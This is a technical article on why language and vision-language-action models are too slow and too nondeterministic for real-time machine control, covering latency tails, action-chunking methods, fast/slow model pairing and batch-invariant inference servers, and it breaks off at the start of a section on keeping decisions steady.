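If 99 calls in 100 take 0.8 seconds and the other takes 10, the average is 0.89 seconds. That is well under a two-second deadline, but 1% of calls still miss it. At one call a second, that makes 36 late answers an hour.

A warehouse manager might accept one late answer in an eight-hour shift. The cart makes 28,800 calls in that time, so 99.997% of the answers would have to arrive on time. Even the 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99 in 100 calls finish, is of little use in checking that requirement, and providers and benchmarks seldom report higher percentiles.

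Reasoning is one cause of a long latency tail, because the model writes more on some inputs than on others. Barazandeh and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, whether to accept a sample, reject it or continue working on it. The 99th-percentile latency was 8.6 seconds with low-effort reasoning and 14.2 seconds with high-effort reasoning, with no detectable improvement in the decisions at high effort. The cart has 6.6 seconds at the junction, so a model with that low-effort latency would be late more than once in a hundred calls.

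Sharing a server also slows answers, because processing many requests together increases the server's total output but slows each answer. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Total tokens per second tripled, but the average speed of each answer roughly halved and answers started later. The number of tokens that could be generated within a 45-second deadline fell from about 1,500 to about 600, and the share of reasoned answers that met the deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

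The operator of that server would have seen throughput triple. A customer who rents capacity from a provider can't see the other requests and only notices that answers are late. A warehouse can also cause the problem if 56 carts share a server and all call it at the start of each second. Spreading the calls over the second would at least avoid the burst.

Retries add to the tail latency, because the time spent on a failed call counts against the same deadline. At the junction, the software could fit two attempts of up to three seconds each into the 6.6 seconds, after which simple code stops the cart. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of failing, both would fail at one junction in 10,000. The true rate will be higher, because an overloaded server is likely to delay the second attempt as well.

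A designer can't simply add the percentiles for separate stages. If each of the five stages exceeds its own time limit in 1% of calls, as many as 5% of calls could exceed at least one limit. The designer can keep that figure to 1% by allowing each stage to exceed its limit in only 0.2% of calls, or can instead time complete calls from the measurement to the command.

### How fast current models are

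Language models are far too slow to directly control the joints of a robot that has to balance. Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs a command about every 12 milliseconds (83 Hz). They paused the simulator during each call because the models they tested were 200 to 400 times too slow. Without the pause, many of the direct-control tests would have failed because of reaction time alone.

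In September, someone tried to use GPT-6 Astra to directly control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 Hz. The attempt lasted only about five seconds because inference was too slow, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

Models built specially for robots come closer. Jung and colleagues measured four recent VLAs that produce whole action chunks, and compared them with the 30 Hz that robots typically need when handling objects in continuous contact:

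| Task and model | Rate needed | Rate measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing on legs, general language models | About 83 Hz | 0.2–0.4 Hz |
| Handling objects, VLAs on an RTX 4090 | 30 Hz | 2.5–8.5 Hz |
| Handling objects, VLAs on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to fit in a robot | 30 Hz | 0.4–3.3 Hz |

One inference took 117 to 396 ms on the RTX 4090 and 304 to 2,603 ms on the Orin, while the control period was 33 ms. The ranges are wide because the models differ greatly. Cosmos-Policy, which generates future video frames as well as movements, was much slower than the others on every machine.

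Compiling the models, which means translating them into code optimised for a particular processor, made some of them much faster. The part of π0.5 that generates movements ran eight times faster. With compiled code where it helped, the slowest round trip in each episode, including data transfer, averaged 136 to 443 milliseconds on the RTX 4090 and 207 to 2,558 on the Orin. Even the best result on any machine, 127 milliseconds on the newer Jetson Thor, was nearly four times the control period.

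An action chunk contains many movements, so the robot doesn't need a new inference for each one. The model can also compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. Both methods make the robot act on older information. Jung and colleagues added 50% to the average slowest round trip when they set their timing, which is a reasonable precaution because some trips take longer than that average.

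A robot arm fixed to a table can't fall over, so slow answers mostly just make its tasks take longer. In Playground's November analysis, the leading language model completed about one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, at roughly $115 per completed task. It took 30 minutes per completed task, including failed attempts, so each attempt must have lasted about three minutes on average.

Playground projects that the time per completed task could fall to about three minutes within a year if progress since September continues. The projection assumes that models will fail less often, not that each call will get faster. This would be valuable to someone who pays for completed tasks, but it would not help a cart that needs an answer in 0.23 seconds.

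Simulated tests give similar task times. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a robot benchmark on which a task took an average of 32.5 minutes and 16.7 planning decisions, or nearly two minutes per decision, including the resulting movement. When the researchers stopped telling the model how far each movement had strayed from its target, the number of decisions rose to 35.6 and the time to 58 minutes. In this test, the feedback avoided many model calls while making the input only a little longer.

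### Trading accuracy for speed

If a model is too slow, the designer can use a smaller one, compress it or tell it to reason less. Each of these may make its decisions worse. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, studied when the exchange is worthwhile. They judge each action by the state of the world when it arrives:

total reward = sum of R(action chosen at *t*, world at *t* + Δ)

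where Δ is the inference latency and *R* the reward for that action. An action that was right at time *t* may earn nothing by *t* + Δ.

Two tests measure how models perform when response time matters. In the first, models trade shares in a simulation based on second-by-second historical prices. The simulation calls a model only when the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds a threshold. It then ranks the models by response time and gives the faster ones better prices. In the second, models play the fighting game *Street Fighter* against each other in real time and receive ratings like those used in chess.

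To adjust the speed gradually, Kang and colleagues wrote a system called FPX, which stores some of a model's numbers with 8 bits and others with 4. Compared with the usual 16 bits, 8 bits can double the speed with almost no loss of quality. Using 4 bits can make the model up to four times faster, but often damages its answers badly. FPX therefore measures how much each layer's output changes when it switches to 4 bits:

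error of a layer = ‖output with 16 bits − output with 4 bits‖ / ‖output with 16 bits‖

Mixed-precision quantization uses 4 bits for the layers where this causes only small errors and keeps 8 bits for the more sensitive ones. Switching any layer from 8 bits to 4 saves about the same amount of time, so the choice of layers can depend on the errors alone, and the number of 4-bit layers determines the speed.

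In the fighting game, models that responded just 20% faster consistently beat slower ones. As compression reduced latency, the win rate rose to a peak, then fell when the decisions became too poor. Trading results also peaked, but bad decisions hurt them more. By choosing the model size and mix of precisions for each task, Kang and colleagues improved the win rate by up to 80% and the daily trading yield by up to 26.52%.

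These are best cases, and the position of the trading peak depends partly on the simulation's rule that prices worsen linearly with response time. The finding that the best speed differs between tasks is more likely to carry over to other systems than either percentage. Although a slow trade earns less, neither test has a hard deadline like the cart's, where an answer is worthless if it arrives after the last safe moment to brake.

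*StreamDecisionBench* (2026) finds the same limit with newer models. It scores the decision in force at each moment while new text keeps arriving. With reasoning turned off, the model Terra responded 0.77 seconds faster at the median and still got 81.9% of decisions right when time didn't count. Its timed score rose to 55.5%. Another model, Luna, became 1.13 seconds faster but lost 46.4 percentage points of untimed accuracy, and its timed score fell to 30.9%. Since turning off reasoning helped one model and hurt the other, a designer has to test the setting on the model they plan to use.

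Testing speed and accuracy separately can still mislead, as Barazandeh and colleagues showed. In their simulation, the software rejects a sample if the model's answer is late, so an answer adds value only if it arrives on time and improves on rejection. It is tempting to multiply the share of answers that arrive on time by their average value. But suppose half the answers arrive on time and are worth 0.05 each, while the late half would have been worth 0.35 each. The average value is 0.2, so the multiplication predicts a gain of 0.1 per decision. The true gain is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If every answer is valid, the overestimate is

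s·(1 − s)·(value of late answers − value of on-time answers)

where *s* is the share that arrives on time.

With a deadline of 2.1 seconds and reasoning at low effort, Haiku's late answers were worth about 0.25 on average and its on-time answers about 0.05. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning were the most valuable, at 0.53, but none of them met the deadline. Multiplying the average value of an answer by the share that were on time suggested that reasoning was about as good as answering directly, but it delivered less than half as much value. A repeat with 300 new decisions confirmed the overestimate but didn't settle which mode was better, so the ranking is uncertain even for this model. Scoring the command the machine would have carried out at the deadline avoids the overestimate.

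### Limiting generation time

The most reliable way to limit generation time is to fix the length of the output, as OpenVLA does with its seven tokens per movement. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, produces an entire action chunk in one pass and generates about 26 times as many movements per second. Designers can get some of the same benefit from a general language model by turning off reasoning and asking for one option from a short list.

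Cutting off a reasoning model doesn't work nearly as well. *Engagement Process* (2026) tested models on 1,000 problems. A model trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer solved 78.6% of them, but only 28.4% within 1,000 tokens. A version trained with a limit of about 16,000 tokens solved 78.2%, but only 3.7% within 1,000. Two models with almost identical accuracy can therefore perform very differently under a short deadline, partly because of the token limits used in training.

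Models can also be trained to adjust their reasoning to the time remaining. In *Timely Machine* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to do this with a tool that reports how much time is left. When the researchers cut the time allowance by a quarter, it finished more tasks on time than ordinary models such as Qwen3-8B, which didn't adapt. On easier mathematics problems, most answers that arrived on time were also correct. On harder ones, finishing on time more often did little to improve accuracy, presumably because those problems needed the extra reasoning.

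Another method is to estimate the response length before generation starts. Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained small predictors to estimate how much reasoning a question needs, then divided a fixed total of tokens among many questions. On school arithmetic problems, this improved accuracy by up to 7.9 percentage points with the same total number of tokens. A control loop could use such an estimate to skip a call that would probably finish too late, but it would still need a time limit because the estimate can be wrong.

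Limiting tokens doesn't limit network or queueing delays. Running the model on a dedicated computer removes most of both. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) did this with three Llama 3 models that advise a driver in simulated traffic. Each model's deadline was its longest time over 300 runs with a fixed prompt format. The deadlines were 186 milliseconds for the model with 1 billion parameters, 250 for 8 billion and 613 for 70 billion.

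The smallest model would even fit into the cart's 0.23 seconds, with about 50 milliseconds to spare. But a later run can be slower than the slowest of the 300 measured, and the paper's own plots still mark missed deadlines. If all runs come from the same distribution, the next one has about a 1 in 301 chance of being slower than all 300. At one call a second, about 12 calls in the first hour would miss a deadline fixed at the slowest measured time.

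## Keeping the machine moving while the model computes

Even when a model call meets its deadline, the machine gets no new output until the call finishes. With synchronous inference, the machine completes its current movements, then stops until the model has computed the next ones. With asynchronous inference, the model computes the next movements while the machine carries out the current ones.

Action chunks let a robot keep moving while the model computes its next actions. π0.5, the VLA that GPT-6 Astra corrected in the Galbot team's tests, outputs 50 actions at a time. On a robot that carries out 50 actions a second, one chunk covers a second of movement. Robots usually carry out only part of each chunk, often about half, before switching to a newer one. Using more of each chunk keeps the motion consistent, but the robot then goes longer without using new camera images.

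A machine that can safely stand still can pause while the model computes, but pausing slows the task. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) points out that pauses also change how the robot moves, so it ends up in situations unlike those in its training data.

### Six steps out of date

Suppose an arm's controller runs at 30 Hz and the model's latency is 200 milliseconds. A control period lasts 33.3 milliseconds, so the delay is 200/33.3 = 6 control steps.

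| Time | What the arm does | What the model does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 ms | Takes a camera image and continues with the old chunk | Starts computing a new chunk from that image |
| 0–200 ms | Carries out six more actions from the old chunk | Continues computing |
| 200 ms | Receives the new chunk and has to switch to it | Can start on the next image |

The first action in the new chunk is for the moment the camera took the image. If the arm carries it out 200 milliseconds later, it makes a movement meant for a position it has already left. A gripper moving at 30 centimetres a second would be 6 centimetres away by then.

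The software can skip the six outdated actions and start with the seventh. That corrects the timing, but the seventh action was planned to follow the six skipped ones, and the arm has carried out six different actions from the old chunk. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new chunk takes it under, so switching between them causes a violent jerk. Averaging the two chunks reduces the jerk but produces a poor path between two good ones. When the researchers added 100 milliseconds of latency to real arms that used averaging, the arms oscillated strongly enough to trigger their protective stops.

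### Fixing the actions already under way

Real-time chunking, the method that Black and colleagues propose, makes the new chunk continue from the old one. It works with models that generate a whole chunk at once, starting with random numbers and refining them over several passes until they form a usable movement. For each call, the software does the following:

1. It estimates the delay *d* in control steps, using the longest of the recent delays.
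2. It fixes the first *d* actions of the new chunk to the old actions that the robot will carry out during the call.
3. It has the model generate the remaining actions from the latest image, while pulling the earlier ones towards the old plan.
4. It switches to the new chunk as soon as the call ends, starting after the fixed actions.

The strength of the pull depends on an action's position *i* in the chunk, counting from zero. If a chunk has *H* actions and the robot carries out *s* of them between calls, the weight is

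- 1 for i < d
- c·(eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1) for d ≤ i < H − s, where c = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)
- 0 for i ≥ H − s

If each chunk has 50 actions, the arm carries out 25 between calls and the delay is 6 actions, then actions 0 to 5 have a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.88 for action 6, 0.19 for action 15 and 0 from action 25 onwards. So the arm can't abruptly reverse at the switch, but the model can still change the later part of the movement.

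Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking in 480 episodes on real robots, with tasks such as striking a match to light a candle and plugging in network cables. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of latency didn't reduce the amount of work that robots using the method completed per minute, whereas robots that stopped and waited became steadily slower as latency increased. Even excluding the pauses, the robots finished the tasks sooner with real-time chunking, apparently because they made fewer mistakes and needed fewer retries.

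Pulling the new plan towards the old one takes extra computation, which raised the model's latency from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by simulating the delay during training. The method chooses a random delay of 0 to 10 steps, gives the model that many actions from the start of a recorded sequence as already fixed, and scores only the model's predictions for the rest. At 50 Hz, this prepares the model for delays of up to 200 milliseconds.

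On real robots that built boxes and made espresso, the trained version had an average latency of 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the original, and performed about equally well. However, it can't pull later actions gently towards the old plan, and engineers have to choose a range of delays before training.

### Predicting where the robot will be

In VLASH, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, change the input to the model instead. The robot's position at the end of the call is largely predictable, because the software already knows which actions it will carry out in the meantime:

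future position = current position + sum of the actions during the call

If the gripper is at 10 centimetres and each of the next six actions moves it 1 centimetre forward, the model receives a position of 16 centimetres along with the current image. It then computes movements that start from there.

Tang and colleagues found that this didn't work with existing models, which relied mostly on the image and little on the position. They therefore retrained the models on examples that pair the same image with several later positions and the correct actions for each. Since the image doesn't change, the model can only get the actions right by using the position.

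With VLASH, π0.5 returned 11 of 20 serves from a human table tennis player. It returned none with synchronous inference, simple asynchronous switching or real-time chunking. In a game of whack-a-mole, it averaged 28.8 hits a round with VLASH and 11 with real-time chunking.

The prediction covers only the robot, so the image still shows the ball where it was when the call began. *EagleVLA* (2026) describes a method that also predicts how the surroundings will look after the committed actions. This could help with a ball in flight, but a prediction from the old image can't include a hand that appeared after the image was taken.

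### Results as the delay grows

Most of these methods had been tested only at short delays, each with its own software. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, May 2026) compared four of them under the same conditions. The fourth, A2C2, adds a small network that uses the latest image to correct the planned action at every control step.

Delays vary widely in practice. For a π0 model running at 50 Hz, Agouzoul lists estimated delays of 2 steps on a Jetson Thor inside the robot and 13 steps on a slow cloud server reached over 4G. SmolVLA, the small open model in the comparison, took 405 milliseconds per chunk on an RTX 3090, which would be about 20 steps at 50 Hz.

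Approximate success rates for SmolVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, were:

| Method | No delay | 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching as soon as the new chunk arrives | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training with delays of up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained with delays of up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

The test gave VLASH an unfair advantage by supplying the robot's true future position instead of an estimate. A2C2 led from 4 steps onwards without this help. It was also the only method that used new images partway through a chunk, which probably helped because the robot carried out all 50 actions before switching.

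In Kinetix, a set of simulated physics tasks involving throwing, catching and balancing, A2C2 again did best. With chunks of 16 actions and a delay of 8 steps, it solved over 90% of tasks, while simple switching solved fewer than 40%. But training with simulated delay held up much better in Kinetix than on LIBERO. Agouzoul suggests that this is because the fixed actions make up a larger share of LIBERO's longer chunks. At a given delay, though, they make up a smaller share of a longer chunk, so this does not explain the difference.

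Real-time chunking is a reasonable choice for short delays when a team can't retrain its model, but a small correcting network looks better for long delays. Agouzoul held the delay constant in each run, so a team whose latency varies should repeat the test with its own measured delays.

### Smooth motion and quick reaction

A robot can move smoothly and still respond late. In *FASTER*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate how long a robot takes to respond to an event that can happen at any moment. Let *L* be the latency and *E* the time the robot spends acting between the start of one call and the start of the next, excluding pauses.

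With asynchronous inference, an event just before the camera takes an image affects the robot's movements after *L*. An event just after the image has to wait for the next one, so the response takes *L* + *E*. With synchronous inference, the robot also pauses for *L* between images, which raises the longest response time to 2L + E. The averages are

synchronous: 1.5·L + 0.5·E

asynchronous: L + 0.5·E

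Overlapping therefore shortens the average response time by only half the latency. If the arm in the timeline carries out 15 actions between calls, *E* is 500 milliseconds and the average response time falls from 550 to 450 milliseconds. Starting a new call every six steps reduces it further, to 300 milliseconds. The response can't take less than the latency of 200 milliseconds, however often the software calls the model.

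Tang and colleagues report that VLASH cut the longest response time on an RTX 4090 from 565 to 65 milliseconds. But their synchronous robot carried out 25 actions between calls, while the asynchronous one called the model continuously. By the formulas above, an asynchronous robot that also carried out 25 actions between calls would take up to 532 milliseconds to respond. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from calling the model more often, which is practical because the robot no longer has to stop for each call.

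FASTER shortens the latency of the first action. Models like π0.5 normally refine the whole chunk of actions about ten times before the robot can use any of it. Lu and colleagues found that the earliest actions need much less refinement, because the current situation largely determines them. They trained the model to finish the first action in one pass and send it to the robot while refining the rest.

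FASTER helps more when the model spends more time on refinement. For π0.5 on an RTX 4090, the time to the first action fell from 80 to 62 milliseconds. For X-VLA, which spends more time on refinement, it fell from 400 to 129 milliseconds on the cheaper RTX 4060, and the average response time fell from 600 to 229 milliseconds. FASTER can't remove the time needed to process the image and instruction or complete the one remaining pass.

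Lu and colleagues also tested on table tennis. Training with simulated delay gave a smoother swing and a somewhat better score than simple switching, but the reaction was just as late. FASTER started the swing earlier, so the racket had time to reach a better angle before hitting the ball. On a separate benchmark with moving objects, *RAVEL* (2026) found that generating actions faster improved performance, as did adding more recent images.

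### Pairing a fast model with a slow one

Another approach is to run two models at different speeds, much as a slow supervisor can sit above a conventional fast controller. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a large vision-language model interprets the scene and instruction. A smaller network combines the large model's latest output with a new camera image and generates the movements.

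In the split system, the small network produced new chunks at 20 Hz whether the large model had 0.8 billion or 8 billion parameters. In the synchronous system, where both parts had to finish before the robot could act, the rate fell from 9.7 to 4.1 Hz as the large model grew. On a real humanoid, the split system succeeded in 23 of 24 pick-and-place trials, compared with 16 of 24 for the synchronous one.

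The small network can follow a moving object, but its information about what the object is and what to do with it comes from an older image. Wang and colleagues therefore train the small network on outputs of varying age from the large model. The two parts can run at very different speeds. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the slow part took about 319 milliseconds and the fast part 4.6.

The same division can work with two language models that write text. To test this, Wen, Ye and colleagues built the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that don't pause for the player (*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, 2025). In *Freeway*, the player crosses lanes of traffic. In *Snake*, the player collects food that soon disappears while avoiding walls and the snake's own growing body. In *Overcooked*, the player cooks with a partner who acts independently. If the model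 has no move ready, the game uses a default, such as keeping the snake going in the same direction.

Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens so that the results wouldn't depend on the speed of a server. The game advanced one step for every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens the model could generate. They compared three kinds of player:

- A reactive player, DeepSeek-V3, chose one move per step without extended reasoning.
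- A planning player, DeepSeek-R1, reasoned for as long as it needed and then carried out a series of moves.
- AgileThinker ran both models in parallel.

AgileThinker's fast model can choose a move without waiting for the slow model to finish. The slow model starts from a snapshot of the game and writes out its reasoning, which may take several game steps. Towards the end of each step, the software gives the fast model the current state of the game and whatever the slow model has written so far. The fast model's prompt includes a warning that this text may be out of date and an instruction to treat the plan as guidance.

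In one game of *Snake*, the reactive player went for the nearest food and hit an obstacle three moves later. R1 was still reasoning about an earlier position when it wrote that this food led to a trap and that there was time to eat it later. AgileThinker's fast model had that unfinished reasoning in its prompt and went towards safer food.

Averaged over the three games at medium difficulty, the scores out of 1 were:

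| Tokens per step | Approximate time per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 6 minutes | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 3 minutes | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The times are based on the 0.047 seconds per token that Wen and colleagues measured on DeepSeek's own service. Planning alone works well when there is enough time, but its moves soon become outdated when there isn't. Forcing R1 to answer within each step usually left it without a valid move.

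A test with real clock time gave the same ranking. With six minutes per step, AgileThinker scored 0.88 in *Freeway*, compared with 0.24 for the reactive player and 0.12 for the planner. It also kept most of its advantage when the two models had to take turns using the same computing capacity.

Pairing a fast model with a slow one doesn't always help. In a repeat with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 on hard games, AgileThinker did slightly worse than the reactive player in two of the three games at 4,000 tokens per step. Little of the slow model's reasoning is ready within that limit, and it may be too old to be useful. The method also needs access to the slow model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic didn't provide. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fast model could use only finished plans. Those plans raised the *Freeway* score from 0.12 to 0.26 at 4,000 tokens per step, a much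 smaller gain than with DeepSeek.

Even the fast model is slow for a robot. AgileThinker did best when it had about 2,000 tokens for each move in *Snake* and *Overcooked* and 5,000 in *Freeway*. At the measured speed, generating 2,000 tokens takes more than a minute and a half. The gym results therefore support using unfinished plans in slow processes, but a machine that moves continuously would need much faster models.

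### When something unexpected happens

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *React When You Need To*, tested how well asynchronous methods deal with surprises. A robot arm controlled at 30 Hz had to pick up a cube and put it on a plate while a person repeatedly moved a hand into its path. Each method had 20 trials:

| Method | Picked up the cube | Avoided the hand | Completed the whole task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
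| Stopping to compute | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Real-time chunking | 15% | 95% | 15% |
| Calling early when the scene changes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Frequent calls let the robot avoid the hand, but repeatedly switching between chunks disturbed the precise movement needed to grasp the cube. Real-time chunking may do better with other settings, since it handled delicate work in Black and colleagues' own tests. But Wu and colleagues' system had the same problem when the interval between calls was fixed: short intervals spoiled the grasp, and long ones led to collisions.

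One solution is to call the model early only if the scene has changed. Up to 15 times a second, a small network compares the current image with the one from the last call and scores the change. Two high scores in a row trigger a new call. This method succeeded at placing an object on a moving plate 85% of the time, compared with 40% for real-time chunking. The network had learned from demonstrations that included similar changes, so the tests are weaker evidence of how it would handle completely unfamiliar events.

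Detection also takes 67 to 133 milliseconds, because it requires two checks and depends on when the hand appears. The model then needs another five control steps, or 167 milliseconds. The arm therefore keeps following a plan made for an empty path for 0.23 to 0.30 seconds after the hand appears, or longer if a call is already running.

General-purpose language models take much longer to respond. Real-time chunking can cover a delay of at most half a chunk. For a chunk of 50 actions at 30 Hz, that is 0.83 seconds, a third of the time the fastest answers took in Berman and colleagues' tests. A longer chunk would keep the machine moving during the call, but all those movements would follow a plan made before the unexpected event.

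## Why identical inputs give different outputs

A language model directing a warehouse cart can contradict its previous plan even when nothing in the warehouse has changed. Given the same description of an aisle twice, it may answer "left" the first time and "right" the second. This variation has four causes: the random draw of each token, rounding errors that depend on what else the server is computing, the provider's changes to the model or its settings, and small differences in wording or sensor readings. Removing one cause usually leaves the others in place.

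### Random sampling

The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the earlier probabilities of 90% for "left" and 10% for "right" unchanged. At 0.5, the software squares them to get 0.81 and 0.01, and after rescaling, "right" has a probability of 1.2%. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

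A tester can also keep a higher temperature and fix the seed, the number from which a program derives its random draws. The same seed produces the same draws, so the tester can collect varied answers and still reproduce each one.

Hosted models often don't allow this much control. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the temperature out of their requests, and some values return an error. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed that makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic". But *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that the company has deprecated the seed in one interface and doesn't offer it in another.

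### Rounding errors that depend on other users

Anthropic has warned developers that identical inputs can give different outputs even at temperature zero. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the sum.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different results for 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4, depending on the order of addition. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000 at every step, so the sum is 1000. If it adds the fours first, it gets 16, then rounds 1016 to 1020. If this sum is a model's score for "right" and "left" scores 1010, the model chooses "left" with the first order and "right" with the second. Real processors usually keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller and matter only when two scores are almost equal.

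In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why the order of addition changes. A server processes several customers' requests in one batch. With a large batch, each core of the graphics processor can do all the adding for one request. With a small batch, that would leave cores idle, so the software splits one request's numbers among several cores and then combines their partial sums. The order therefore depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time.

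Identical requests can get different answers because the server processes each one in a batch with other customers' requests, which the sender doesn't control. If the server received the same batch twice, it would return the same answers. Engineers had often blamed the differences on processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last bit.

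To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Both continuations are correct, but later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the 8 texts diverged from the rest at that point. The other 992 still had almost 900 tokens to come, and a difference at any of those could split them further. If the model outputs only a direction for the cart, there are far fewer tokens at which its outputs can diverge. A model that reasons first may write hundreds of tokens before the direction, and one changed word early on can lead it to a different conclusion.

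*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on the probabilities themselves across several models, processors and batch sizes. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. So rounding is unlikely to make the cart drive into an obviously blocked aisle, but it may well change which of two reasonable routes the cart takes.

### The cost of a repeatable server

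*CoRun* (2026) defines an inference program as batch-invariant if a request's output doesn't depend on what else is in the batch or on the request's position in it. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics processor, to add each request's numbers in a fixed order. All 1,000 Feynman texts were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers, the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42.

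Two widely used open-source serving programs now have a mode designed to keep outputs the same regardless of batch size. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as still in beta and lists the models its developers have tested, including two small ones that accept images. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes seeds for repeatable sampling above temperature zero and a built-in test that sends the same prompt in batches of different sizes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's mode caused an average slowdown of 34.35%.

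In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured larger slowdowns on servers with several graphics processors. The two built-in modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, depending on the program, the model and the traffic. Their own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels but makes the choice among them independent of the batch.

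The cart has about 6.6 seconds to get an answer at a junction. An answer that normally takes 3 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating tokens, would take about 5 to 31 seconds with the built-in modes and at most 3.5 seconds with Detent.

On a shared server, one customer's request for repeatable output can also slow down customers who don't need it. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single such request cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, because every request had to go through the slower kernels. It proposes generating tokens at full speed, recomputing them in a fixed order and rolling back wherever the results differ. *CoRun* instead pads batches to a repeatable size.

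According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, even these settings guarantee the same results only on the same hardware and vLLM version. A team that gives the cart its own computer and processes one request at a time should get most of the benefit without a special mode, because the batch size never changes. Xin and colleagues note that reusing stored results from an earlier prompt can still regroup the additions.

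### Changes made by the provider

A provider can change a model's outputs even when the customer's code stays the same. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists silent model updates and replaced kernels among the causes. To limit their effect, the study used a fixed model version where the provider offered one and ran the methods it compared on the same day.

OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, and a new value indicates that something has changed on OpenAI's side. But Microsoft says that answers can vary even when both the seed and the fingerprint match. Cohere, another provider, warns that model updates may invalidate a seed.

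Documented changes can cause just as much trouble. Claude Opus 5.5 reasons at medium effort by default, and Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. A request that doesn't specify the effort still works after a switch from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, but the change "shows up only as different cost, latency, and results", according to Anthropic's guide.

The guide also describes a change between model versions that could stop a control loop. Fable 5.1 usually obeyed an instruction to answer without deliberating, but Fable 5.2 may reason anyway at medium effort and above. This reasoning counts towards the limit on output tokens, so a call with a low limit can end before the answer begins. If a designer had capped the cart's answers at 50 tokens, switching from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 could leave the cart without commands.

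### Small differences in the input

Two inputs from a moving cart are almost never identical. A distance sensor reads 2.04 metres and then 2.06, or the software adds the current time to the prompt. These differences change the input tokens, which can change the model's choice when two options are almost equally likely. If the model answers "left" for one reading and "right" for the other, a batch-invariant server will reproduce both answers.

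Rounding the readings before they go into the prompt removes some of this noise. To one decimal place, every reading from 1.96 to 2.04 metres becomes 2.0. But 2.06 becomes 2.1, so a cart whose readings vary slightly around 2.05 still sends two different prompts. Rewording the instructions can also change the decision, even if a person would consider the two versions equivalent. How often a small change in the readings or the wording does this depends on the model and the prompt, so the team has to measure it.

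### Left, then right

Because identical prompts can yield different outputs, Du and Chan treat the settings that a language model sends to a fast controller as a random draw, and the whole machine as a system that switches between settings. Switching can be harmful even when every setting is acceptable. A standard result in control theory is that a machine can be stable under each of two controllers but unstable when switched between them.

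Suppose a ladder blocks the cart's aisle, the detours to the left and right are about equally long, and the software asks the model for a direction every second. If the model answers "left" with probability *p* and the answers are independent, two consecutive answers differ with probability

2·p·(1 − p)

That is 18% if *p* is 90% and 50% if *p* is 50%.

Each reversal takes the cart back over ground it has already covered. Suppose the cart moves at half a metre per second and has to get 5 metres from its starting point, in either direction, to leave the junction. This takes 10 seconds if the choice stays the same, but an average of 100 seconds if the direction is a coin toss every second, because a random walk needs n² steps on average to get *n* steps from its start. A real cart should do better, since every metre it moves left shortens the left-hand detour, but only if the prompt includes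 the new position and the model uses it.

### Keeping a decision steady

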